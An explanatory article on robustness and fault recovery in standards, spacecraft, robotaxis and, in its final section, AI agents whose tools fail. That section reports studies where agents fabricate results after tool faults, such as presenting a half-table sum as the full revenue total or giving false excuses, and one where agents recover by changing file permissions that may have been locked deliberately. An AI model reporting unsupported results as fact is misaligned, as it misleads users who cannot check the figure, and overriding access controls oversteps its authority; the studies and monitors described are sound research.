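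Some writers merge or reverse the terms. Avižienis and colleagues list resilience as a synonym of fault tolerance, and complain that introducing supposedly new concepts is "unnecessarily confusing". Laprie later agreed that this was the usual meaning of resilience in computing, but proposed using the word for dependability that persists through changes, including unforeseen ones. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)* (2025), an entry in an online reference work for systems engineers, calls robustness a basic attribute of resilience. Chamon and colleagues point out that the ecologist C. S. Holling used "engineering resilience" for what they call robustness.

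The same three events can therefore have quite different names:

| | Expected gust, vehicle holds its position | Motor fails as foreseen, spare takes over | Unforeseen storm, vehicle changes how it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avižienis and colleagues | robustness | fault tolerance | robustness |
| Lussier and colleagues | robustness, read loosely | fault tolerance | robustness |
| Kazman and colleagues | robustness | robustness | robustness |
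| Prorok and colleagues | robustness | unclear | resilience |
| Chamon and colleagues | robustness | robustness if the 1 m limit still holds | resilience if the limit has to move |
| Zhao and colleagues | robustness | fault tolerance | resilience |

Withstanding a gust is the only case for which everyone uses nearly the same term. The word "resilient" or "robust" in a data sheet is not enough on its own to tell a reader whether the system has ever been tested with a motor switched off.

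### Definitions in standards

The scope of the word matters most in standards and laws, where it determines what a supplier has to test. ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, an international vocabulary for systems and software engineering, uses something close to the narrow meaning. Its 2010 definition, as SEBoK quotes it, closely matches the one in the 1990 IEEE glossary, which software testers often start from. Under both, a robust system or component works correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful surroundings. A tester would therefore send the vehicle false position readings and expose it to strong wind, but would not have to stop its motor.

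The words "or component" in the definition complicate this. If the tester examines only the vehicle's control program, the position sensor is part of the program's environment, and a failed sensor is a source of invalid inputs. A supplier who applied the definition to every component would test many of the vehicle's internal failures.

Kazman and colleagues note that the 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 25010, a software quality standard, doesn't define robustness. It covers component failure under fault tolerance, which means operating as intended despite hardware or software faults, and recoverability, which means restoring the affected data and the desired state after an interruption or failure. If the vehicle's program crashes in a wind of 0.1 m/s and takes 15 s to restart, the vehicle drifts about 1.5 m from its mark, so it has not tolerated the fault. With a gain of 2 per second, it is back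 inside its limit within a second of the restart, so it could still pass a test of recoverability.

AI standards mostly focus on data and the system's surroundings. Tamponi and colleagues report that ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, lists threats such as unseen, biased, adversarial or invalid data, external interference and environmental conditions, but the list doesn't include component failures such as a dead processor. ISO/IEC 22989, the general vocabulary for AI, refers to performance under "any circumstances", as does the standard on neural networks that Tamponi and colleagues criticise. That wording includes component failure only because it includes everything. In its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), NIST, the US standards agency, asks for performance under "a variety of circumstances", which leaves the developer to choose them.

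### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act goes further than these definitions by including internal faults. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the requirement to be as resilient as possible covers faults "within the system or the environment in which the system operates". The article thus uses resilience to explain robustness. It says a provider may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, methods that Lussier and colleagues would assign to fault tolerance. It covers deliberate attacks separately, under cybersecurity.

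Applied to the vehicle on its line, the different texts would require different tests:

| Text | What a tester would have to do |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 (2010), robustness | send false readings and apply strong wind |
| ISO/IEC 25010 (2011), fault tolerance | stop the motor or crash the program, and check that the vehicle stays within 1 m |
| ISO/IEC 25010 (2011), recoverability | let the vehicle fail, and check that it restores its data and returns to its mark |
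| ISO/IEC 22989, robustness | test every possible condition, which nobody can do |
| NIST framework, robustness | test several conditions of the developer's choice |
| AI Act, Article 15 | disturb the vehicle from outside and break its parts, preferably also both at once |

Because Article 15 sets no thresholds, "as resilient as possible" could mean one spare motor or three. Published guidance doesn't settle the question for component failure. Tamponi and colleagues treat robustness as a matter of how changes in the input affect a model's performance, so an assessment based on their approach could leave out faults within the system. A guide from Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), has a section on redundancy and backup plans, but its worked example is a program that detects false complaints. The test changes 5% of the words at random and measures how the results vary, so a program could pass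 it while running on a server with no backup.

High-risk systems don't have to comply with Article 15 yet. The EU postponed the rules with an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III (AKOS, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*) and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The preamble of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) gives the late preparation of standards as one reason complying had become harder than expected.

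The standard on robustness is particularly late. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard, and a provider who follows an accepted one is presumed to conform with the Act. In December 2025, AESIA still expected the key document to be part 2 of a planned standard, EN 18229, titled "Accuracy and Robustness". By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed part 2 as "Transparency" and showed no part on robustness. The German standards body lists a new project for part 5, "Robustness", in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, with a start date of 4 August 2026. Part 5 could still include or exclude component failure. The international committee on AI standards is meanwhile preparing a separate series on functional safety, the discipline that traditionally deals with hardware faults.

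The Act's preamble also affects what counts as a sufficient response. AESIA quotes recital 75, which describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when certain anomalies occur or it leaves predetermined boundaries. A provider could therefore argue that a system that detects a failed component and stops is robust under the Act, even though its users lose the service. Stopping is reasonable for a program that ranks employees for promotion, because a person can do the ranking the next day. But if the vehicle on its line responds to a fault by stopping its motor, the wind soon carries it past its limit.

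## Recovery when no human can step in in time

A system has to recover without immediate human intervention when a failure would do irreversible harm sooner than a person could do something useful about it. For the vehicle on its line, stopping the motor could still be the right response if somebody could reach it soon enough, which in a wind of 0.1 m/s means within 10 seconds.

### Time to criticality

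In a draft handbook on fault management, NASA (2012) defines the time to criticality as the time a failure's effects take to reach a "critical failure effect", one that irrevocably compromises an objective of the system. If the response takes time, the time available to start it ends earlier, at the last moment when it can still prevent the harm. For example, a car that needs 40 m to brake must start braking at least 40 m before a wall.

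Let T be the time to criticality and H the time from the failure to the earliest useful human action. H includes the time for an alarm to reach somebody, for that person to understand it and choose a response, and for the response to take effect. The human comes too late if

H > T

and the system then has to manage alone, which requires

detection + diagnosis + action < T

Suppose the vehicle's sensor sticks in a wind of 0.1 m/s, so that T is 10 s. The computer notices after 2 s, the alarm takes 1 s to arrive, and an operator needs 5 s to understand it and 4 s to respond. H is therefore 12 s and the operator responds too late, whereas switching to a second sensor took 2.5 s. In half the wind, T doubles to 20 s. The two sensors then take 4 s to disagree by the same amount, which raises H to 14 s, so the operator responds in time. Anyone who claims that the vehicle needs no human help therefore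 has to specify the wind speed.

H also depends on what kind of help the failure requires. Suppose a crewless ship loses propulsion and drifts at 1 m/s towards rocks 20 km away, which it will reach in about five and a half hours. A remote operator could restart a crashed engine controller within minutes, but if the propeller shaft has broken, the ship needs a tug, which might take 12 hours to arrive.

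| Failure | Time to criticality | Earliest useful human action |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle on its line: sensor sticks in a wind of 0.1 m/s | 10 s | 12 s |
| Car on a bend: steering program stops | about 2 s | up to 10 s, by a driver who was not watching the road |
| Crewless ship 200 m from a breakwater: propulsion stops | 200 s | about 5 minutes, by a remote operator |
| Same ship 20 km from rocks: shaft breaks | 5.6 hours | 12 hours, by a tug |
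| Mars lander: radar fails during a seven-minute descent | under 7 minutes | at least 10 minutes, because of the speed of light |

The figures for the car and the ship are only illustrations. In *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment*, Gorman and Payne (2019) point out that the user of an ordinary machine can foresee trouble and shut down whatever is at risk, but a crewless ship may have no such user and needs its own means of protection. They list knowledge, preparation, material and energy as the resources for this, and treat the available time as the constraint that determines whether the ship has enough of them. For example, if a flood would sink the ship in five minutes, a spare pump that takes ten minutes to start would not save it.

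### Safe states

A system that can't restore its service within T may still be able to reach a safe state, a condition it can hold for a while without causing harm or losing the mission. It has to reach that state before T runs out and hold it for longer than H.

Spacecraft engineers write both into their requirements. ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), a standard from a body of European space agencies and industry associations, defines safe mode as one that a spacecraft can sustain by itself for much longer than ground controllers need to react, while staying in permanent contact. For deep-space missions, it recommends that the spacecraft be able to stay in this mode for at least 10 days plus the longest solar conjunction, when the Sun interferes with radio contact. A spacecraft that can't reach safe mode, for example because a solar flare has blinded its star tracker, switches to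 survival mode. This also keeps the spacecraft safe, but contact may be intermittent and recovery extremely complex.

The previous edition, ECSS (2008), distinguished two levels of on-board failure handling:

- At level F1, the spacecraft isolates the failed equipment, reports the problem and puts itself in a safe state. It has to stay safe for a set period after a single failure, without help from the ground.
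- At level F2, it also returns to normal operation by itself within a set time and goes back to producing whatever the mission is for, such as images.

A hovering drone that lands after losing a sensor would be at level F1, and one that switches to a second sensor and holds its position would be at level F2. The 2025 edition drops the two labels but keeps much of what they meant. A spacecraft must keep working through some failures, and after the others it must enter safe mode, which it may leave only under ground control.

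How long a machine can hold a safe state depends on its supplies as well as its design. A stopped car can't wait indefinitely, because once its battery is flat, it can't move aside even if somebody tells it to. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that Waymo's driverless taxis ran out of charge while idling in holiday gridlock in July 2026 and blocked traffic for hours.

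### Cassini and the cost of stopping

On 1 July 2004, the Cassini spacecraft had to fire its main engine for about 96 minutes to slow down enough for Saturn's gravity to capture it. Radio signals took about 84 minutes each way. If the engine had stopped just after it started, a command sent from Earth in response could not have reached Cassini until about 168 minutes later, more than an hour after the burn was due to end.

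After a serious fault, a spacecraft normally stops what it is doing, points its solar panels or antenna in a safe direction and waits. If Cassini had done this during its burn to enter orbit around Saturn, it would have flown past the planet intact but lost its main mission. Its engineers therefore gave it a second main engine and software that could switch engines and continue the burn without waiting for commands from Earth. The insertion shows why the mission needed level F2, but because the first engine worked, it is not evidence that the switch would have succeeded.

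More generally, according to NASA's draft handbook, critical events such as launch, orbit insertion and docking usually need a "fail-operational" response, in which the system keeps working, rather than a "fail-safe" one, in which it switches to a safe state. The two can be combined. In one strategy from Airbus' *AOCS/GNC Autonomy & FDIR* (2019), a set of slides on spacecraft control, the spacecraft enters safe mode to let disturbances settle, then restarts the critical sequence by itself within a time budget of 5 to 60 minutes. This works only if the event can tolerate the pause.

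### Handing back to a driver

Cars can usually stop, and SAE J3016, the car industry's standard classification of driving automation, separates systems by who or what has to stop them. At Level 3, the system drives in certain conditions, and a person has to be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system has to reach a "minimal risk condition" without help. The car is then stable and stopped, which lowers the risk of a crash when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip.

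UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, combines the two approaches. The car first prompts the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre to bring itself to a stop, normally no sooner than 10 s after the prompt. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre at once.

At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car covers 361 m in those 10 s. It has to steer and brake for the whole distance, so it needs redundancy even when a driver is available, although the driver shortens the time the backup has to last. A Level 4 car has to choose a suitable place to stop by itself, and its backup has to last until it has stopped there.

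### Five premises

NASA's handbook defines failure tolerance as the ability to perform a function despite "a specified number of coincident, independent failure causes of specified types". That definition assumes that someone has listed the types of failure and that failures are independent. Defining an unattended machine's robustness as recovery from component failure also assumes that the machine detects the failure in time, that it can recover with its own resources, and that somebody eventually repairs it. Two well-documented incidents with driverless taxis in San Francisco tested most of these assumptions.

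### The Cruise collision: listing and detection

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her. According to Cruise's statement, the car misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 m), dragging her.

GM's Cruise robotaxi was trying to reach a safer place when it dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises a technical review by the engineering firm Exponent, which found that the car was moving to the kerb at up to 7.7 miles per hour. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb but did not register this because its estimated location was wrong. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to its left-side camera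 the whole time, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* adds that Exponent found nothing wrong with the sensors or the car's maintenance.

Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes software designed to respond to a collision with a manoeuvre that minimises safety risks and disruption. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* identifies a defect in all 950 copies of the software that could make the car pull over when it should have stayed still.

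The list of failures therefore included collisions, and the car responded to them by pulling over, which is sensible after another car scrapes its side on a busy road. The list evidently had no separate case for a person under the car. The assumption that the car would detect the failure was only partly met, because the software detected an impact but got its type wrong. This was a failure of the collision detection component, but a test that unplugged sensors or crashed programs would not have found it. The recovery action itself caused the injury from the dragging, so recovery actions need their own analysis of what could go wrong.

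The list would still be incomplete with this case added. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars, which now serve 15 US cities, keep running into situations they have no script for.

NASA's handbook offers a partial solution. It says a safing strategy should protect a spacecraft from every identifiable dangerous situation, such as loss of power or orientation control, even if engineers can't think of a fault that would cause it. Engineers therefore list effects instead of causes. This suits a spacecraft in empty space, where nearly all dangers show up as low power, wrong temperature, wrong orientation or lost contact. It is harder on a street, where the danger depends on what is around the car. Cruise's car had to recognise, using its own perception, that a person might be in contact with it.

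Detection also has to be fast enough. NASA's software engineering handbook acknowledges that engineers can't ensure that a system will detect or isolate every catastrophic fault in time, or that there will always be a way to recover from a fault it has found.

### The San Francisco power cut: local recovery and independence

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It says it introduced the requests out of caution during its early deployment, and that the approach had worked in smaller power cuts.

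According to Waymo's filing to the California regulator (Waymo, 2026), 829 cars operated in the affected area for at least some of the time between noon and 11 p.m. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual number, and answers slowed down. Some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo notes that the count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

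The city's account is less reassuring. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 separate reports of incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. The city says its records undercount the problem because staff were busy with the emergency. It also can't tell how long the 1,593 stops lasted or where they happened, because Waymo treats that data as confidential. Waymo's 96% figure shows that the cars could nearly always continue eventually, but not that they did so soon enough.

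No part of any car had to fail for this to happen. The cars could cross dark junctions, but their procedure included a step that only a remote person could complete. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. If the remote staff are counted as part of the system, one of its components was overloaded.

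Suppose a company has 20 remote assistants who each need 30 s per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. Normally 10 requests arrive each minute and no car has to wait. If a power cut raises this to 50 a minute, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait 7.5 minutes. The queue stops growing only when so many cars are in it that few are left to make new requests.

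H therefore depends on how many other cars need help at the same moment, and a test with one car can't reveal that dependence. The power cut also affected several safeguards at once. It darkened the signals and caused traffic jams for anyone who had to fetch a car. It had also reached Waymo's own premises, which led the company to start recalling cars to its depot at about 3 p.m.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. This moves part of the decision from remote staff to the car, which makes local recovery more likely. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that after a badly handled blackout, regulators should demand some proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

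An even clearer case of a shared cause followed in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) reports, citing the traffic police, that more than 100 cars of Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped at about the same time. Some passengers stayed inside for up to 90 minutes because they couldn't open the doors or were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. The article gives no cause, but independent faults would almost never stop 100 cars in one evening. If each car had a 1% chance of breaking down that evening, a fleet of 1,000 would lose about ten.

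### Spares that nobody replaces

Recovery usually leaves a system with less protection than before. Avižienis and colleagues count repair by an outside agent as maintenance, not fault tolerance, so a definition of robustness can easily omit it. But for a machine that runs for years, such repair may matter more than anything the machine does by itself.

Take the pair of units from earlier, in which each fails on average once in 10,000 hours and the system always recovers from the first failure. Without repair, the pair lasts 15,000 hours on average, or 1.7 years. Now suppose a technician replaces a failed unit at rate m. After each first failure, the repair races against the failure of the second unit, and the second unit fails first with probability a/(a + m). The mean life becomes

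(3a + m)/(2a²)

If a repair takes a day on average, the second unit fails before the first is repaired only about once in 420 times, and the mean life of the pair is about 240 years. The calculation leaves out shared causes of failure, which would shorten that life considerably. But repair still accounts for most of the benefit that people associate with having a backup.

More spares are a poor substitute if they all run at the same time. While n units are running, the next failure comes after 1/(na) on average, so the mean life of the whole set is

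(1/a) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n)

Ten units running at the same time last only 2.9 times as long as one. If spares don't age while they are switched off, ten used one after another last ten times as long as one, but a spare may not work when the system needs it. ECSS recommends a way to check the health of an unused unit before it goes into service.

Whether redundancy is enough also depends on how long the mission lasts. Without repair, the pair's probability of failure rises from about 0.01% over 100 hours to 40% over 10,000 hours. A crewless ship on a week's crossing and a probe on a ten-year voyage could carry the same equipment and pass the same test of recovery from one failure, but it would be reasonable to rely on that equipment only for the ship's crossing. Gorman and Payne note that a ship with a degraded part may have to continue at reduced capability until a human can restore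 it. A robustness claim for an unattended machine should therefore include the number of failures the machine can tolerate before someone has to visit.

### False alarms

A system can also start recovery when nothing has failed. In a presentation, the satellite manufacturer Thales Alenia Space (2011) described how brief electrical disturbances in electronic components had set off false alarms. Depending on where the disturbance occurred, the satellite switched to a backup unit, turned off its instruments, or changed processors and went into safe mode. These responses stopped the satellites' service.

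The usual protection against false alarms is to wait for confirmation. Suppose a program checks a sensor once a second, and noise pushes a healthy reading over the alarm threshold once in a thousand checks. An alarm triggered by a single reading would go off about 86 times a day. If the program requires three such readings in a row, and the noise in each is independent, false alarms come about once in 32 years. ECSS forbids alarms based on a single sample for this reason. A disturbance that lasts several seconds would still cause a false alarm. The two extra readings also delay detection by 2 s. In that time, the vehicle on its line drifts 0.2 m, and a car on a bend might already have left its lane.

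False alarms also use up spares. ECSS doesn't allow a spacecraft's software to switch a subsystem back to a unit it suspects has failed, because the spacecraft could otherwise switch endlessly between two units. A false alarm can therefore keep a healthy unit out of use until ground operators clear it. If the unit that replaced it fails in the meantime, the spacecraft has no backup.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the spacecraft responds. The engineers of five satellite missions built on the Proteus platform wanted a safe state after any problem and as few spurious interruptions as possible. According to Thales Alenia Space, they had the satellites detect and isolate faults on board and left recovery to the ground. A needless switch to safe mode then loses some observing time. During Cassini's burn at Saturn, a needless stop could have ended the mission, so a critical event calls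 for higher alarm thresholds as well as faster recovery.

### A remote human in the recovery plan

People can still be part of the plan if the machine can wait for them. They can recognise situations that nobody listed in advance and take days over a diagnosis, as ground controllers do. In ECSS's hierarchy, each level passes the failures it can't handle to the level above, and the ground is at the top. A remote person can also check a recovery action before it does harm. If the Cruise car had stayed where it hit the pedestrian, somebody could have looked at its left camera image before it moved again.

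The objection to relying on a remote human is that the human is also a component, and can be slow, overloaded or cut off. San Francisco's officials expect earthquakes and widespread communication failures, which would increase demand for remote help while cutting the links to it. Someone else may then have to do the work. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at a hearing on the power cut, the city and Waymo agreed that the cars rely too much on firefighters and police to move them. The city has asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of each fleet, and exercises to test them.

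Both arguments imply that a plan may rely on a remote human only if the machine's safe state will outlast the slowest response on a bad day. A car parked at the kerb of a quiet street could stay there safely for the 53 minutes that the dispatcher spent on the phone. A car stopped in the middle of a junction is stable too, but it becomes dangerous as soon as an ambulance needs to get past. It could pull over before asking for help, but it would first have to confirm that nobody was underneath, because the pedestrian in 2023 was dragged during that manoeuvre.

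## AI agents whose tools fail

AI agents built on language models often work for long periods without anyone watching, so they also have to recover from failures by themselves. A language model only produces text. To do anything else, it needs a surrounding program, called a harness, that connects it to tools such as a file reader, a database or a web service. The model and the harness work in a loop:

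1. The model writes a request that names a tool and its inputs.
2. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads.
3. The model requests another tool or gives its final answer.

Suppose a company asks an agent for last month's total sales, which the model has to look up in the company's database. If the database is down, that is a component failure for the whole agent but an external fault for the model. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) treat such failures as external faults. Their paper, *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, examines tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting agents to tools.

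### Loud and quiet failures

A tool failure is loud if the result contains an error message, and quiet if the result looks normal but its content is wrong. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the two in 1,920 trials with six models and 24 tasks. A program inserted at most one fault per trial. The loud faults were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed input. The quiet fault was a wrong value in the right format, such as a number changed by 20 to 60%.

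Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with a loud failure but only 58.8% of trials with a quiet one. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked correctly, so some of the apparent detections of quiet failures may have been false alarms. For one pair of models, Kraishan added an instruction to check every result, but detection of quiet failures barely changed, going from 60.6% to 59.6%.

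### Three studies with different results

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define fault robustness as a ratio:

fault robustness = accuracy with injected faults / normal accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's accuracy when its tools sometimes fail by its normal accuracy, and cap the ratio at 1. A ratio of 0.9 means that the agent keeps 90% of its normal accuracy. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. One set has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and calculation, and the other has 26 airline customer service tasks. They injected faults into 20% of tool calls. Most models scored close to 1 on the airline tasks and high on the others. They conclude that models handle technical failures gracefully, while some lose much more accuracy when a user rephrases a request.

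Iannillo and colleagues injected faults in proportion to how often developers had reported them. To find those proportions, they used a language model to classify 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public collections of MCP tool software. About 91% of the faults were permanent. Explicit errors made up 71%, wrong content returned without an error 19%, and delays or missing responses the rest.

The experiment used 25 tasks, two open models (gpt-oss-20B and the larger gpt-oss-120B) and three agent frameworks. Each combination ran three times without the fault-injection program, three times with the program passing everything through unchanged, and three times with it injecting faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. Another language model scored the answers. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 when the program passed everything through to 3.23 with faults. The agents still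 finished more than 90% of the runs with faults, but usually with a much worse answer.

The larger model did not keep a larger share of its normal score than the smaller one. The estimated difference was −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to 0.37), so the experiment can't rule out a moderate advantage or disadvantage for the larger model.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four models 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. They injected nine kinds of fault, in 2,100 runs altogether, and made sure that every task had another route to the right answer. They sorted the outcomes into three groups:

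- A correct recovery reaches the right result, by whatever route.
- An honest failure admits that the data is unavailable, or states no result.
- A fabrication states a wrong or unsupported result as fact, even if the model did not invent it.

Depending on the model, 19 to 68% of runs ended in a correct recovery and 6 to 26% in a fabrication.

| | Rabanser and colleagues | Iannillo and colleagues | Kaynar and colleagues |
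|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| Tasks | 191 | 25 | 30 |
| How long faults last | one call | 91% permanent | six of nine kinds persist |
| Truncated data | 5% of faults | not tested | part of one of the nine kinds |
| Result | most ratios high or near 1 | score falls by 60% | 46% correct, 17% fabricated, 37% honest failure |

### Faults that never reach the model

The fault models explain much of this apparent conflict. Rabanser and colleagues write that the agent may retry a failed call up to three times. In their published pseudocode, however, the injection program does the retrying itself. The three attempts succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the model sees a fault only if all three fail. The probability of this is

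0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105

Only about 10% of the injected faults therefore reach the model. The program injects faults into 20% of calls, so the model receives a fault in about 2% of them. In the other calls it gets a correct result, at most 0.3 seconds late.

If the experiments followed this pseudocode, an agent that makes ten calls per task would see at least one fault in about 19% of tasks. Without the hidden retries, the figure would be 89%. Now suppose that an agent is fragile and keeps only 40% of its accuracy on the tasks where it sees a fault. Its fault robustness would still be

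1 − 0.19 × (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.89

The faults that do reach the model are also easy to deal with, because each new call has a 98% chance of working and the agent usually only has to try again. Truncated or incomplete data accounts for 5% of faults, or about one call in a thousand.

The high ratios may still be realistic for agents whose harness retries failed calls automatically, but they are weak evidence about what the model does when retrying doesn't help.

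Iannillo and colleagues tested nearly the opposite case, in which most agents had no working tool for the whole task. Their program picks a fault at the first tool call, and a permanent fault affects every later call to any tool. This may be why the larger model did no better, since even a very capable model can't get the data without a working tool. Developers are also more likely to report persistent failures than brief ones, so Iannillo and colleagues call their mix of faults a stress profile, which doesn't predict how often tools fail in ordinary use.

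The scores also don't distinguish a good response to such a failure from a bad one. One agent scored zero on every measure even though it told the user that its map search wasn't working and offered to try something else.

An earlier test used milder faults and found smaller losses. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) gave agents 20 tasks, such as booking meetings and flights, and injected one kind of fault at a time. Agents completed 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with partial responses and 93.75% with rate limits, which are refusals because of too many requests. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but each percentage comes from only 80 runs. One run failed with timeouts and five failed with rate limits.

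Many runs probably had no faults. The scheduling tasks needed about two calls on average, and Gupta's medium setting injects faults into 17.5% of calls, so about two thirds of scheduling runs would have none.

### Partial data and denied access

Kaynar and colleagues found that the type of fault explained more of the variation in fabrication than the choice of model did. Their "partial success" fault type includes truncated data.

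| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

Denied access was the hardest fault to recover from, but the agents usually admitted the failure. Partial data was easier to recover from but produced far more wrong answers. The 38.3% probably understates the problem, because the partial-data fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred. For example, the program can't shorten a result that has only one row.

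Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of a failed tool's result affects how often agents fabricate an answer. They kept the tool and the moment of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit denial.

On persistent faults, agents that retried more often fabricated less often. Those that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it at most once. With partial or malformed data, there is usually no visible failure, and in 91% of those runs the agent requested the faulty data again at most once. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion", because the agent accepts the bad data when it first receives it and builds its answer on it.

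The results for denied access also depend on what the agent is allowed to do. In the main experiment, agents could not change file permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct recovery on this fault rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Changing permissions counts as recovery in the experiment, but in a company somebody may have locked the file on purpose. A claim that an agent recovers from denied access therefore has to specify which repairs the agent is allowed to make.

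### A sales total from half a table

In one of Kaynar and colleagues' runs, the agent had to add up the revenue in a table, and the correct total was $48,750. The run went wrong as follows:

1. The agent read the table, and the tool returned only half of the rows, without an error message.
2. The agent added up the revenue in those rows and got 32,000.
3. It reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00".

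The tool failed at the first step, which left an error in the text the model was working from. The addition was correct, but the agent as a whole failed when it gave the user a total that was $16,750 too low. A user would have no obvious reason to doubt that total.

The agent needs a second source of information, such as a separate count of the rows. Repeating the addition can't reveal the mistake, and neither can rereading the table if the tool truncates it in the same place, as it did in this experiment. If the database reports eight rows and the agent has received four, the agent can fetch the rest or tell the user that the total is incomplete.

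Truncation is less dangerous when it removes the whole answer. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked gemini-2.5-flash for single values, such as an account balance, that its tool never returned in usable form. The model gave a dishonest response, meaning an unsupported value or a false excuse, in 3.5% of cases where the result ended before the value, 45.3% where a placeholder such as "[REDACTED]" replaced the value, and none where the tool reported an error. A missing balance is easy to notice, but a model can still calculate a total from half a sales table without noticing that the rest is missing.

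### Checking answers against tool outputs

Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor to their agents. A second, stronger language model watches the run after an error and can suggest a different approach. Before the agent submits its answer, a program checks whether the main numbers appear in any tool output. It also recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent received. The language model then checks only whether the answer addresses the original question. If a check fails, the agent can revise its answer once.

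| | No monitor | Full monitor | Program checks without the final language-model check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recovery, all faults | 45.6% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Fabrication, all faults | 17.3% | 10.8% | 13.4% |
| Fabrication, partial data | 38.3% | 32.1% | 40.7% |

The monitor helped overall, but much less with partial data. In the sales example, the figure of 32,000 passes the check because it is the correct sum of the rows the agent received. The check tests whether an answer follows from the tool outputs, not whether the outputs are complete. The language model in the monitor starts monitoring only after an error. In 224 of the 324 monitored runs with the partial-data fault, the monitor never acted.

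Using a program for most of the checks matters because an early version of the monitor, which only asked the language model whether an answer was fabricated, often rejected correct answers. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones. The final version still has this problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less with the monitor, but its rate of correct recoveries fell by 5.7 percentage points. The monitor also added an average of 6.4 model calls per run for agents that took about 11 steps.

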